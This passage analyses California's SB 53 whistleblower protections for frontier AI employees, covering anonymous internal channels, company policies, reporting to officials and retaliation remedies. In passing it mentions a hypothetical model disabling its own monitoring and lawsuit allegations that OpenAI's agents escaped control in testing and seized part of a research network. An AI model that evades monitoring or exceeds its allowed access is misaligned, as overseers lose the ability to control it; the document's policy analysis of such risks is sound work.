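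Manipulation and misinformation are mostly not covered either. Spreading false medical advice is not on the list, even if a model persuades millions of people to refuse a vaccine and thousands die. Fraud is partly covered, because the list includes theft by false pretences when a model acts without human oversight. The employee would still have to show that the fraud could cause more than $1 billion in losses and endanger public health or safety.

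Bloomberg Government mentions other harms that SB 53's definition does not cover, including biased hiring, rising energy costs and damage to children's mental health. Discrimination in hiring is often illegal already, so an employee could report it under section 1102.5. She would have no similar protection for warning that a lawful new data centre will raise electricity prices.

Loss of control is on the list, but a warning about it may still not be protected. If an employee expects an escaped model to kill ten people, the harm is too small. Human extinction is easily large enough, but an employee who thinks future systems could cause it must connect that danger to something her employer is doing now. A test showing that the company's newest model disables its own monitoring might be enough, but a general argument that superintelligent AI would be impossible to control probably would not.

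## The anonymous internal reporting channel

A covered employee who sees a catastrophic danger can report it to a manager or to the government. If she works for a large frontier developer, SB 53 also entitles her to report it anonymously within the company. In an article for Tech Policy Press, Sophie Luskin criticized the law's whistleblower provisions overall but counted the internal channel and the notice of rights as progress.

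### One report, from filing to the boardroom

Suppose a researcher tests models for a large frontier developer. On 10 January she finds that a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons often fails. Her manager has seen the result and still wants to release the model in February. The researcher decides to report the danger anonymously.

Section 1107.1(e), which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the company to offer "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. A covered employee may use it to report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency chapter. She only needs to believe in good faith what she reports, so she could file before she has finished checking it.

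The company must then send her a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. She should hear by about 10 February and again by about 10 March. The act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so a company could perhaps meet this duty for months by writing that it is still investigating and has taken no action. Even that would be useful to her because, as LawAI points out, an employee who finds the response inadequate can take the concern outside the company.

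At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. LawAI considers this the channel's most important feature because it lets the board see what worries employees and how managers respond. But if the company shares its reports at the end of March, the directors may first learn of the researcher's concern weeks after the model's release. A sensible company would send the directors an urgent report sooner, though the act does not require it to.

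If the researcher alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share her report with that person, but must still share it with the other officers and directors. Read literally, this exception doesn't forbid the company from showing the report to the accused person. It also applies only if she alleges wrongdoing. If she writes that the model is dangerous without criticising the chief executive who approved its release, the chief executive will receive the report too.

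### Answering someone the company can't identify

A company can send the monthly updates through an online mailbox. The employee writes her report on a website, often one that an outside firm runs, and receives a case number and a random password. The company posts updates and questions to the case, and she logs in to read them and reply. Neither side needs the other's email address. An unsigned letter would not work as well, because the company would have no way to reply.

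OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes a similar system, the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports, spoken or written. Staff can use it to ask for more information or propose a meeting without learning who made the report. OpenAI promises that it cannot access metadata that would identify the person.

The content of a report can still identify its author. If only six people have seen a test result, describing it narrows the search to those six, and an answer to a follow-up question may narrow it further. Leaving out details is safer for the employee, but it makes the report harder to check. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

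### The notice of rights

A frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by writing to them every year or by posting a notice at work. If it posts the notice, it must also give equivalent notice to new covered employees and, periodically, to those who work remotely.

Employees may be reluctant to ask about these rights. AIWI's *AI Companies*, its campaign page on whistleblowing policies, cites a former insider who said managers automatically found out when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If all employees receive the same notice, they can read about their rights without revealing an interest in them.

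SB 53 doesn't require companies to train anyone. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide for employers, recommends putting trained people in charge of the channel and teaching AI development staff to recognise signs of catastrophic risk.

### Where the process can fail

SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process. LawAI worries that a company could have the process run by its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive whose conduct employees might want to report. Either choice could deter employees from reporting. The act also sets no rules on confidentiality. A court might well find a process unreasonable if an accused executive read every report first, but employees can't be sure until someone brings a case. The act's $1 million penalty does not apply to the duty to provide a reporting process.

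LawAI notes that the law doesn't expressly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. Managers could check who had opened a particular test file and claim that they were only investigating the reported danger. The employee could answer that a process isn't anonymous if the company tries to identify the people who use it. That seems the better reading, since the law lets employees report "anonymously", but an express ban would protect them much more reliably.

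A whistleblower is easier to identify if few people can use the channel. METR (2026) summarises the duty as providing an anonymous process for risk management staff, and a company that read the law this way might exclude everyone else. At a company with 60 covered employees out of 3,000, this would rule out 98% of staff as the author before anyone read the report. Opening the channel to all staff would hide the author better and bring in more information. LawAI thinks section 1102.5 would protect other employees who used the channel to report violations of law, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require companies to let them use it.

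Using the channel also requires less evidence than SB 53's protection from retaliation. The researcher can properly use the channel to report a sincere hunch, but section 1107.1(a) protects her only if she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. If the company identifies her and demotes her, she may have no claim under that subdivision. California could protect every good-faith report made through the channel. Employers would probably object that this shields people who raise unfounded fears, but these reports go only to the company, which can investigate and close them.

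If the compliance officer who reads the anonymous reports has no authority over the researcher and is not a covered employee, section 1107.1(a) does not list the officer as a protected recipient. The company would have a weak argument that the report is therefore unprotected, because it chose the officer itself, and LawAI reads the act as clearly forbidding retaliation against people entitled to use the channel. Anonymity could cause more trouble in practice, because an employee who is fired has to connect the firing to her report, and her managers may say they did not know she wrote it.

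The National Whistleblower Center generally advises against using internal channels, especially when a company's legal department handles the reports, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the agency documented.

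Most people report inside the company first, so most victims of retaliation would be internal reporters even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. This makes the second figure less alarming. The difference between the two figures may reflect some extra risk, but the figures describe different groups of people.

### Whether reports to the board invite lawsuits

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written before the bill passed, makes nearly the opposite criticism. It calls the anonymous process a "discovery goldmine", meaning that people who sue a company could demand the reports as evidence. After an accident, for example, shareholders could use a quarterly report to argue that directors had known about the danger and done nothing. The essay predicts that companies will respond with defensive paperwork instead of better safety practices.

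It proposes three amendments:

- preserve lawyer-client confidentiality, and the similar protection for lawyers' working papers, for anonymous reports and summaries of them;
- keep the summaries out of other parties' hands in lawsuits, while letting regulators see them under a court's protective order;
- send reports to the board's audit or ethics committee, and pass only the important ones to the full board.

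The final law contains none of these. The prediction about paperwork is plausible, since CEB already advises companies to keep detailed logs to help show compliance. But a written record can also improve safety, because a director has a good reason to act promptly on a warning if she knows the minutes will show when she received it.

Some evidence suggests that internal reports don't lead to more lawsuits. AIWI's campaign page cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reporting and get sued less. The study also can't show what would happen if directors ignored a warning of catastrophe.

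The confidentiality amendments could hurt the employees who use the channel. A researcher who lost her job might need the company's records of her report to show why she lost it. AIWI criticises OpenAI's policy for giving no assurance that the company won't use attorney-client privilege to withhold such records. A company that wanted to use the privilege this way would also have more reason to put its lawyers in charge of the channel.

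The committee proposal is more attractive. A few directors could read the reports closely and meet more often than the full board, and there would be little harm in letting them, rather than managers, decide which reports go further. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends keeping SB 53's quarterly sharing with officers and directors and making the channel independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control.

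The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because they feared exposing trade secrets. An internal report poses little risk of exposing them unless it comes out in a lawsuit, and even then courts can limit who sees confidential evidence.

### What the companies have built

Much of the public information about these channels comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gives survey answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The table uses both sources, but its entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come only from the survey and date from November 2025.

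| Company | People covered | Who runs the channel or receives reports | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Compliance team | Anonymous messages in both directions |
| Anthropic | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside tool |
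| Google DeepMind | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Board or audit committee, with compliance, legal and HR staff | Anonymous reports with technical protections |
| xAI | Employees | Compliance or legal department | Anonymous reports, but no specified technical protections |

OpenAI accepts a much wider range of concerns than SB 53 requires, including any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. It aims to reply to misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but for safety concerns it promises only to follow up and tell the person when the review has ended.

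The compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee, or conclude that the company is already handling the decision properly. OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation. Under the policy alone, the researcher in the example could wait months for news, but SB 53 entitles her to a monthly update.

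AIWI found that OpenAI's January 2026 revision had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. The policy still contained no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, the notice of rights, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, though OpenAI may do all of this in practice. AIWI also inferred from the channel's openness that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered employees. That inference is generous, because a company can let everyone use a reporting line without conceding that SB 53 protects them all.

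OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may help an employee with incomplete evidence. The policy defines good faith as a "reasonable belief", and for a safety concern, the employee only needs to reasonably believe that the concern deserves more attention. The "reasonable belief" wording sounds stricter than SB 53's test for using the channel, but such a belief is far easier to show than a catastrophic danger. However, a promise in a company policy may not be enforceable in court.

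Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists several ways for staff to raise concerns: an emergency alert system, a forum for general safety suggestions and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. The whistleblowing policy that Anthropic published in December 2025 covers only violations of that framework. It would not cover a danger that the framework permits, although SB 53 requires a large developer's channel to accept reports of such dangers. Unpublished policies may fill this gap, since Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that staff could also report credible safety concerns even when no specific policy had been broken.

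Anthropic's choice to send reports to its Responsible Scaling Officer is debatable. He presumably knows the framework well, but a report that the company has broken it may be a complaint about his own decisions. Anthropic sends reports about the officer's behaviour to the president, which helps only if the employee realises that the officer is part of the problem.

Google DeepMind described the strictest deadlines, telling the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reports an outcome within 90. It said employees may go to company leaders or regulators if it misses a deadline. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that only Google's general code of conduct was public, so outsiders can't easily check these commitments. AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that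 ranked Google among the bottom three.

xAI said that its unpublished policy covers violations of laws and regulations, and it set no deadlines for responding. If that is still true, the policy would exclude a lawful but catastrophic danger. SB 53 would not allow this if xAI is now a large frontier developer, which LawAI did not think it was in January 2026. In June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) listed "employee escalation" among the ways that critical incidents might come to light.

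Meta's code of conduct forbids retaliation and links to an online reporting line. It also refers to a whistleblower policy, but the institute could not find a public copy in November 2025. The institute's account of Meta's public documents does not cover who runs the line or whether it accepts anonymous reports.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable but judged that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The index's summary does not name the person involved. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director, from promoting her book about the company. Employees who know about that case may hesitate to trust the reporting line, however well Meta has designed it.

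The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing.

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI is asking companies for two levels of openness, in a campaign that had more than 35 signatories by December 2025. The first is to publish their whole whistleblowing policy, including who has enforceable rights under it and how long investigations take. AIWI argues that this would not harm companies competitively, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets.

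The second level is to publish evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints and how satisfied whistleblowers were. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases. A low number of reports is hard to interpret, because it may mean that a company has few problems or that its staff are afraid to report them.

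No AI company had reached the second level when AIWI compiled its ratings. Anthropic came closest in December 2025, when it committed to monitor its system and have it reviewed internally and externally, but it did not promise to publish the results.

SB 53 requires neither level. Large frontier developers already have to publish their safety frameworks, so legislators could require them to publish their whistleblowing policies too.

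### How the channel compares with the letter's second principle

The right-to-warn letter asked for more than an anonymous inbox inside the company.

| The letter's second principle | Section 1107.1(e) |
|---|---|
| Anonymity that people can verify | Anonymity, but no means of verifying it |
| Open to current and former employees | Open to covered employees |
| Reaches the board | Reaches officers and directors at least quarterly |
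| Reaches regulators | No |
| Reaches an independent expert organisation | No |

An employee can also contact the Attorney General's hotline but must do so separately, whereas William Saunders wanted a concern to reach the board and outside bodies together. Under SB 53, managers may have a report for almost three months before the directors see it, and the directors cannot independently check whether managers left one out. An outside firm running the reporting website could send every report straight to a board committee. Ganz and Koch recommend letting employees report directly to the board.

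Employees would also need outside help to verify that the channel is anonymous. OpenAI's promise about metadata may be true, but employees can't inspect the system themselves. An independent security expert could test whether the company can trace reports, then publish the result. Using an outside tool, as Anthropic does, reduces the need to trust the employer, although the employer is still the tool provider's customer.

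Some companies include former staff, though SB 53 probably doesn't require it. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its policy places no limits on former employees, while Google DeepMind offers them fewer channels. OpenAI's main policy covers people who currently work for the company or provide services to it, and an appendix extends its protections to former employees where European Union law requires this. A former employee of OpenAI's Dublin office may therefore have rights under the policy that one from San Francisco lacks.

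No independent organisation receives reports under SB 53. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. It could help the researcher decide whether her worry about the safeguard makes sense, but SB 53 would not protect her if she showed those experts the test results.

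## Reporting to officials and going public

A covered employee can go to officials without first trying the company's internal channel. But SB 53 protects her only if she goes to the officials it specifies, and it doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist or an outside safety organisation.

### The recipients SB 53 names

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names "the Attorney General" and "a federal authority" as outside recipients for a report of catastrophic danger. Tech Policy Press objects that "the Attorney General" could mean either California's or the federal one. The ambiguity probably doesn't matter, because the act lets covered employees make the same reports through the California Attorney General's existing hotline, and the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

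The second term is more of a problem because the act doesn't define it. The FBI clearly qualifies, but LawAI warns that members of Congress may not. A court could decide that an "authority" must have power to investigate or give orders, which a single senator lacks. The employee could reply that the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids this problem by listing members of Congress and congressional committees as recipients, and California could do the same.

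The table shows how section 1107.1 and the older section 1102.5 together treat a covered employee's report.

| Recipient | Catastrophic danger, no law broken | Violation of law |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Federal agency | Protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear, though testimony to an official inquiry is protected |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Not protected | Protected |
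| European Union's AI Office | Probably not protected | Unclear |
| Independent safety organisation | Not protected | Not protected |
| Journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

Companies must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), and large developers also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. OES should therefore know more than any other state office about what the companies disclose. Yet a researcher who tells OES that a summary omits a lawful but catastrophic danger is protected only if she reasonably believes the omission broke the law.

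The bill's history may explain this. In the version the California State Assembly analysed in mid-2025, the Attorney General ran the incident reporting system, so one office would have received reports from both companies and employees. Legislators later moved incident reports to OES but left the Attorney General as the recipient in the whistleblower chapter. Adding OES to the list would be a simple amendment.

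For now, an employee should report a danger to the Attorney General, who may forward the report to "appropriate state agencies". These presumably include OES, but nothing requires him to forward it.

### What the Attorney General can do

The hotline is much older than SB 53, and legislators designed it for reports of legal violations. The statute that created it, Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, requires the Attorney General to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. That works well for reports of unpaid wages, because California has an agency that handles them, but no state agency is responsible for deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release.

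LawAI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to violations. But the act lets the Attorney General send an employee's report to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, so a warning about dangerous but lawful conduct could at least reach people who can change the law.

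Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, suggests that he has more room to act than LawAI thought. The suit concerns the Hugging Face attack, which the state had decided was not reportable under SB 53. Bonta relied on older laws instead. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, while public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares. He is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

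Neither law depends on SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so an employee's report of a danger below that threshold could be useful to the Attorney General even though section 1107.1 wouldn't protect the employee for making it. But Bonta sued after an attack on a real company, and the court has yet to rule on his theory. It would be harder to persuade a judge to stop a release because of a worrying test result.

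The case also shows why the state needs insiders who know which internal records exist and can tell investigators what to ask for. According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). These are allegations in a lawsuit.

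### What stays secret

Officials must keep a hotline caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review, according to the version of the hotline statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. LawAI's statement that reports to the Attorney General carry no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality is therefore too strong for hotline calls. However, the statute doesn't require confidentiality at later stages, and it refers only to calls, so an employee who writes a letter may not get confidentiality even during the initial review.

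SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The exemption doesn't mention reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, though the records law's general exceptions may cover some of them. It also doesn't bind federal agencies, which follow their own disclosure rules.

Before forwarding a report to other officials, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Surprisingly, the list doesn't include the risk of identifying the employee who made the report. A careful office would remove her name first, but the details might still identify her to anyone who knows the company.

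From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the covered employees' reports his office has reviewed. He must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. Because so few companies are covered, he may be able to publish little more than a total.

The act doesn't require the summary to include the outcomes of the reports. Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities publish outcomes and processing times along with the number of cases. The number of cases alone wouldn't show whether an office had investigated the warnings it received.

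### Whether the state is ready

In January 2026, OES had no official reporting system and gave only contact details, according to Today's General Counsel's *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It has since opened a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents and submit summaries of internal risk assessments, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The portal has no category for an employee's warning about a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident.

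The Attorney General's office appears to have published less. Ganz and Koch reported that the office had announced it was hiring an AI expert, but there is no sign of a separate channel or guidance for AI employees, which leaves them the general hotline. *Dropping a Dime in California* (2010) found that callers heard a recorded message encouraging employees to notify an appropriate government agency. The system may well have changed since then, but a researcher with evidence about a biological weapon would want to know that someone qualified will answer.

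OES is gaining some expertise too. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, now works at OES. The report, by Ziosi and colleagues, still lists stronger evaluation of AI systems among California's needs. Ganz and Koch hope OES will use SB 53 to demand detailed risk assessments from the companies, which would leave less for whistleblowers to reveal. The act's text gives them limited support, because it requires OES to set up a way to submit the summaries but doesn't expressly let OES decide what the summaries contain.

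AI employees seem to have little faith in government. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier laboratory staff by AIWI, Koch's organisation, in which every respondent was either "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

Their article gives neither the number of respondents nor how AIWI found them, so the 100% figure is hard to interpret. If AIWI had asked ten randomly chosen people, the result would be compatible with about a quarter of all staff being confident. With a hundred people, that share would fall to about 3%. People who answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey may also be unusually distrustful. The question also combined whether officials would understand a concern with whether they would act on it, and an engineer might expect the first but not the second. The survey is reasonable evidence that distrust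 exists, but it can't show how common it is.

Employees who distrust California's authorities could instead report to the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models and has opened its own whistleblowing channel. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on setting up the channel, suggest that American insiders might prefer it if they can't find an expert office at home. However, foreign regulators are not on SB 53's list, and it is unclear whether section 1102.5's phrase "government or law enforcement agency" covers them. An engineer in San Francisco who reports to the AI Office could therefore lose her legal protection at home.

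### Talking to outside experts

The right-to-warn letter called for staff to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California law lets companies decide whether to allow this, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how uncertain that arrangement can be.

One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR had been part of his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni to OpenAI's safety leadership, says that the company was still writing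 its rules for the investigation during it. The letter adds that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed.

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its information policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, had a different dispute with the company, over access to an executive's email. OpenAI also shared an internal memo stating that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

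Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and SB 53 does little to help the researchers find out. If Korbak had taken evidence of a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a court could have examined whether OpenAI fired him for it. But SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to METR, however relevant its expertise, so a court might never examine whether OpenAI fired him for what he told METR.

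The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A clear statement would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because people follow rules better when they know them. Sam Altman has also promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This would bring more experts inside the company, but employees would still need permission to speak freely to them.

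### The third principle and public criticism

Under the letter's third principle, companies would let employees raise concerns about risk in public as long as the employees protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. No California law requires this. Practice has moved somewhat in that direction, at least for opinions. NPR reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394, compared with the four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter.

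Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, which may protect an engineer who signs a petition or campaigns for a slowdown in AI development without revealing test results. Her legal position would be much weaker if she published the internal evaluation that had convinced her to campaign.

### The fourth principle and a last resort

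The right-to-warn letter's fourth principle would let staff publish confidential information about risk once other processes had failed. SB 53 has no such provision, and LawAI notes that the act doesn't expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. For example, a researcher might learn on a Friday night that her company will release a dangerous model in the morning. If she leaves a message on the hotline, hears nothing and calls a newspaper, SB 53 protects the message but not the call.

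Federal employees have a legal right to go public about some dangers, but engineers at private AI companies have no equivalent right. The Whistleblower Protection Act lets federal employees disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to anyone, including the press, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights, despite his agency's own secrecy regulations. Ganz and Koch write that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistently ignored wrongdoing. They add that such a rule would be "unprecedented in the US", which overlooks the protection federal employees already have.

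The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive comes closer to what the letter's signatories wanted because it applies to private companies. It protects people who go public after authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, or who reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. But it covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, so it too can exclude dangers that don't involve breaking a rule.

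Recent events give some support to a last-resort right to go public. Press coverage led OpenAI to drop its equity threats within a week, whereas the complaint to the SEC about its secrecy agreements has had no known result. California is also relying on speech that its whistleblower law doesn't protect, since Bonta's complaint quotes a public warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

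The main argument against such a right is that a whistleblower can't take back a public disclosure. If an engineer misreads a test and tells the Attorney General that a model can design a pathogen, an expert can find the mistake and end the inquiry. If she tells a newspaper instead, the company may suffer for her error. Even if she is right, criminals may learn from her disclosure which model to try. She can also give officials the technical details they need to check her claim. A responsible whistleblower would withhold many of those details from the public for safety, which would make her claim harder to verify.

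These are good reasons for having employees go to officials first, but they are less convincing once officials have had the evidence and done nothing. California could protect a public disclosure made after the Attorney General has had a fixed time to respond, if it reveals no more than necessary. At present an employee has no way of knowing when officials have failed to act, because SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to reply to her. The EU directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

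A deadline alone would not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet only three days after the company found them in control of part of its research network. At minimum, Ganz and Koch would protect public disclosure of an imminent and material danger, which might cover such a case if the threatened harm were serious enough. But that minimum would do little for an employee who believes her company is running a 1% risk of catastrophe every year. She would need the right to go public if officials did not respond for a long time, which the letter's signatories also asked for.

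## Retaliation claims, remedies and the first disputes

If an employee loses her job for taking good evidence to the right official, SB 53 lets her sue under rules of proof that help her more than those in most employment cases, and she may be able to return to work before trial. The act is much less clear about the money she can recover. Almost a year after the act took effect, no public court filing appears to rely on section 1107.1, so the best guide to how courts will apply it is older California law with similar wording.

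### Proving that the report mattered

Suppose the researcher who found the failing bioweapons safeguard tells the Attorney General about it in January. In March the company dismisses her, citing test files she had copied to her own laptop against its policy.

Under section 1107.1(g), which Counsel Stack reproduces, a dismissed employee's case has two stages. In the first, she has to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. She also has to show that the law protected the report.

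An employee can win a retaliation claim even if her report was not the company's main reason for acting against her. She would probably succeed if managers discussed the report in emails about her future, or searched her laptop only after hearing about it. But the claim would probably fail if nobody involved in the decision knew about the report, however suspicious the timing.

The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". Under California's standard jury instructions, that standard means showing that something is highly probable. If a judge thought it only 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her just for copying the files, the company would lose.

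It is also not enough that the policy allowed dismissal. Suppose 12 other employees had copied files in the previous two years. If the company had dismissed two and warned ten, it would struggle to show that it would have dismissed the researcher even without her report. If it had dismissed 11, and its security team had flagged her laptop before she contacted the Attorney General, it would have a good chance of winning even if her managers were furious about the report. If it won, she would probably get nothing. In *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), a California appeals court treated this kind of proof as a complete defence under section 1102.5, the general whistleblower rule.

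In many employment cases, a worker has to prove that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. The California Supreme Court rejected that requirement for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, said his manager had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this, and the company later dismissed him, citing poor performance. SB 53 uses almost the same wording as section 1102.5, so the researcher could admit copying the files and still win.

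She would have been safer leaving the files where they were. Section 1107.1 protects an employee who discloses information but doesn't expressly let her take documents to support the disclosure. She could have described the files to the Attorney General, who can subpoena them.

### An order before trial

A trial may be years away, but section 1107.1(h) lets the researcher ask a court for a temporary order soon after her dismissal, as long as she notifies the company. She only has to show "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees from using their rights.

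This is easier than getting an ordinary injunction. California judges usually weigh each side's chance of winning against the harm each would suffer in the meantime, and they often treat lost wages as harm that money can repair later. Under SB 53, the judge "shall" grant appropriate relief once the researcher shows reasonable cause. The judge still has some choice about what relief is "appropriate", and one who didn't want to force the company to give her access to unreleased models could perhaps order it to keep paying her instead.

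The order normally lasts until a court or agency decides the case, unless the judge sets an earlier date. An appeal does not suspend it. This exception matters most for reinstatement. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order that requires someone to take action, such as rehiring an employee, so without the exception the company could keep the researcher out of her job just by appealing.

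If a whistleblower wins, the court may make the company pay her reasonable legal fees. The section doesn't let a winning company recover its fees from her, which makes suing less risky and may help her find a lawyer.

### Whether weak claims could block dismissals

Critics of the bill thought employees could abuse the early injunction. *More on SB 53* calls it a "layoff shield" and says some people nicknamed the bill the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act". The essay predicts that an employee facing dismissal could file a whistleblower claim with hardly any evidence, block the dismissal for months and push the company into a settlement. Vague terms such as "loss of control" would make the claim easy to construct.

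The standard is low, as the essay says, but not as low as it suggests. An employee must give the judge reason to believe that the company retaliated against her, which requires some link between a protected report and the dismissal. Someone who first mentions a danger after learning that she is about to lose her job will have trouble showing that link. The essay's proposal to require the link expressly would make the law clearer without changing it much.

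It also suggests making employees post a bond. California's general rules already require a bond from most people who obtain a preliminary injunction, and section 1107.1 makes no exception. Another proposal, a faster appeal while the injunction stays in force, would protect companies from a judge's mistake and place little burden on employees.

Under the statute, a temporary order also does not stop a company from disciplining or dismissing an employee for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim. If the researcher won a temporary order and then harassed a colleague, the company could dismiss her for that. But this exception covers misconduct, which a layoff usually doesn't involve. A company that closes a whole team to save money would have to convince the judge that one member's earlier report had nothing to do with the closure. The essay's criticism is strongest here, although a company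 with a dated list of layoffs and a business reason for each should usually be able to answer the claim.

Experience with California's general whistleblower law is also reassuring. Since 2018, section 1102.62 of the Labor Code has let any employee who sues under section 1102.5 seek a similar injunction, which requires the same showing and stays in force during an appeal. California's technology companies have still laid off many thousands of people. SB 53 could produce more doubtful claims than the older rule because an employee need not point to a broken law, but it applies to far fewer workers.

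### How much money is at stake

Commentators disagree about whether a dismissed employee can recover damages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for employers, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, says covered employees may seek damages "for any harm suffered". Tech Policy Press objects that the law doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and expects lawsuits over what employees can claim.

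The code supports the objection. Section 1107.1 mentions injunctions and legal fees but not damages. Section 1105 preserves an employee's right to damages for violations of the Labor Code chapter that contains section 1102.5, but legislators put SB 53's protections in a separate chapter. A company could argue that legislators left damages out deliberately. The employee could answer that legislators plainly expected people to sue under section 1107.1, and that a lawsuit would do little for an employee who found another job before trial if she couldn't recover lost pay.

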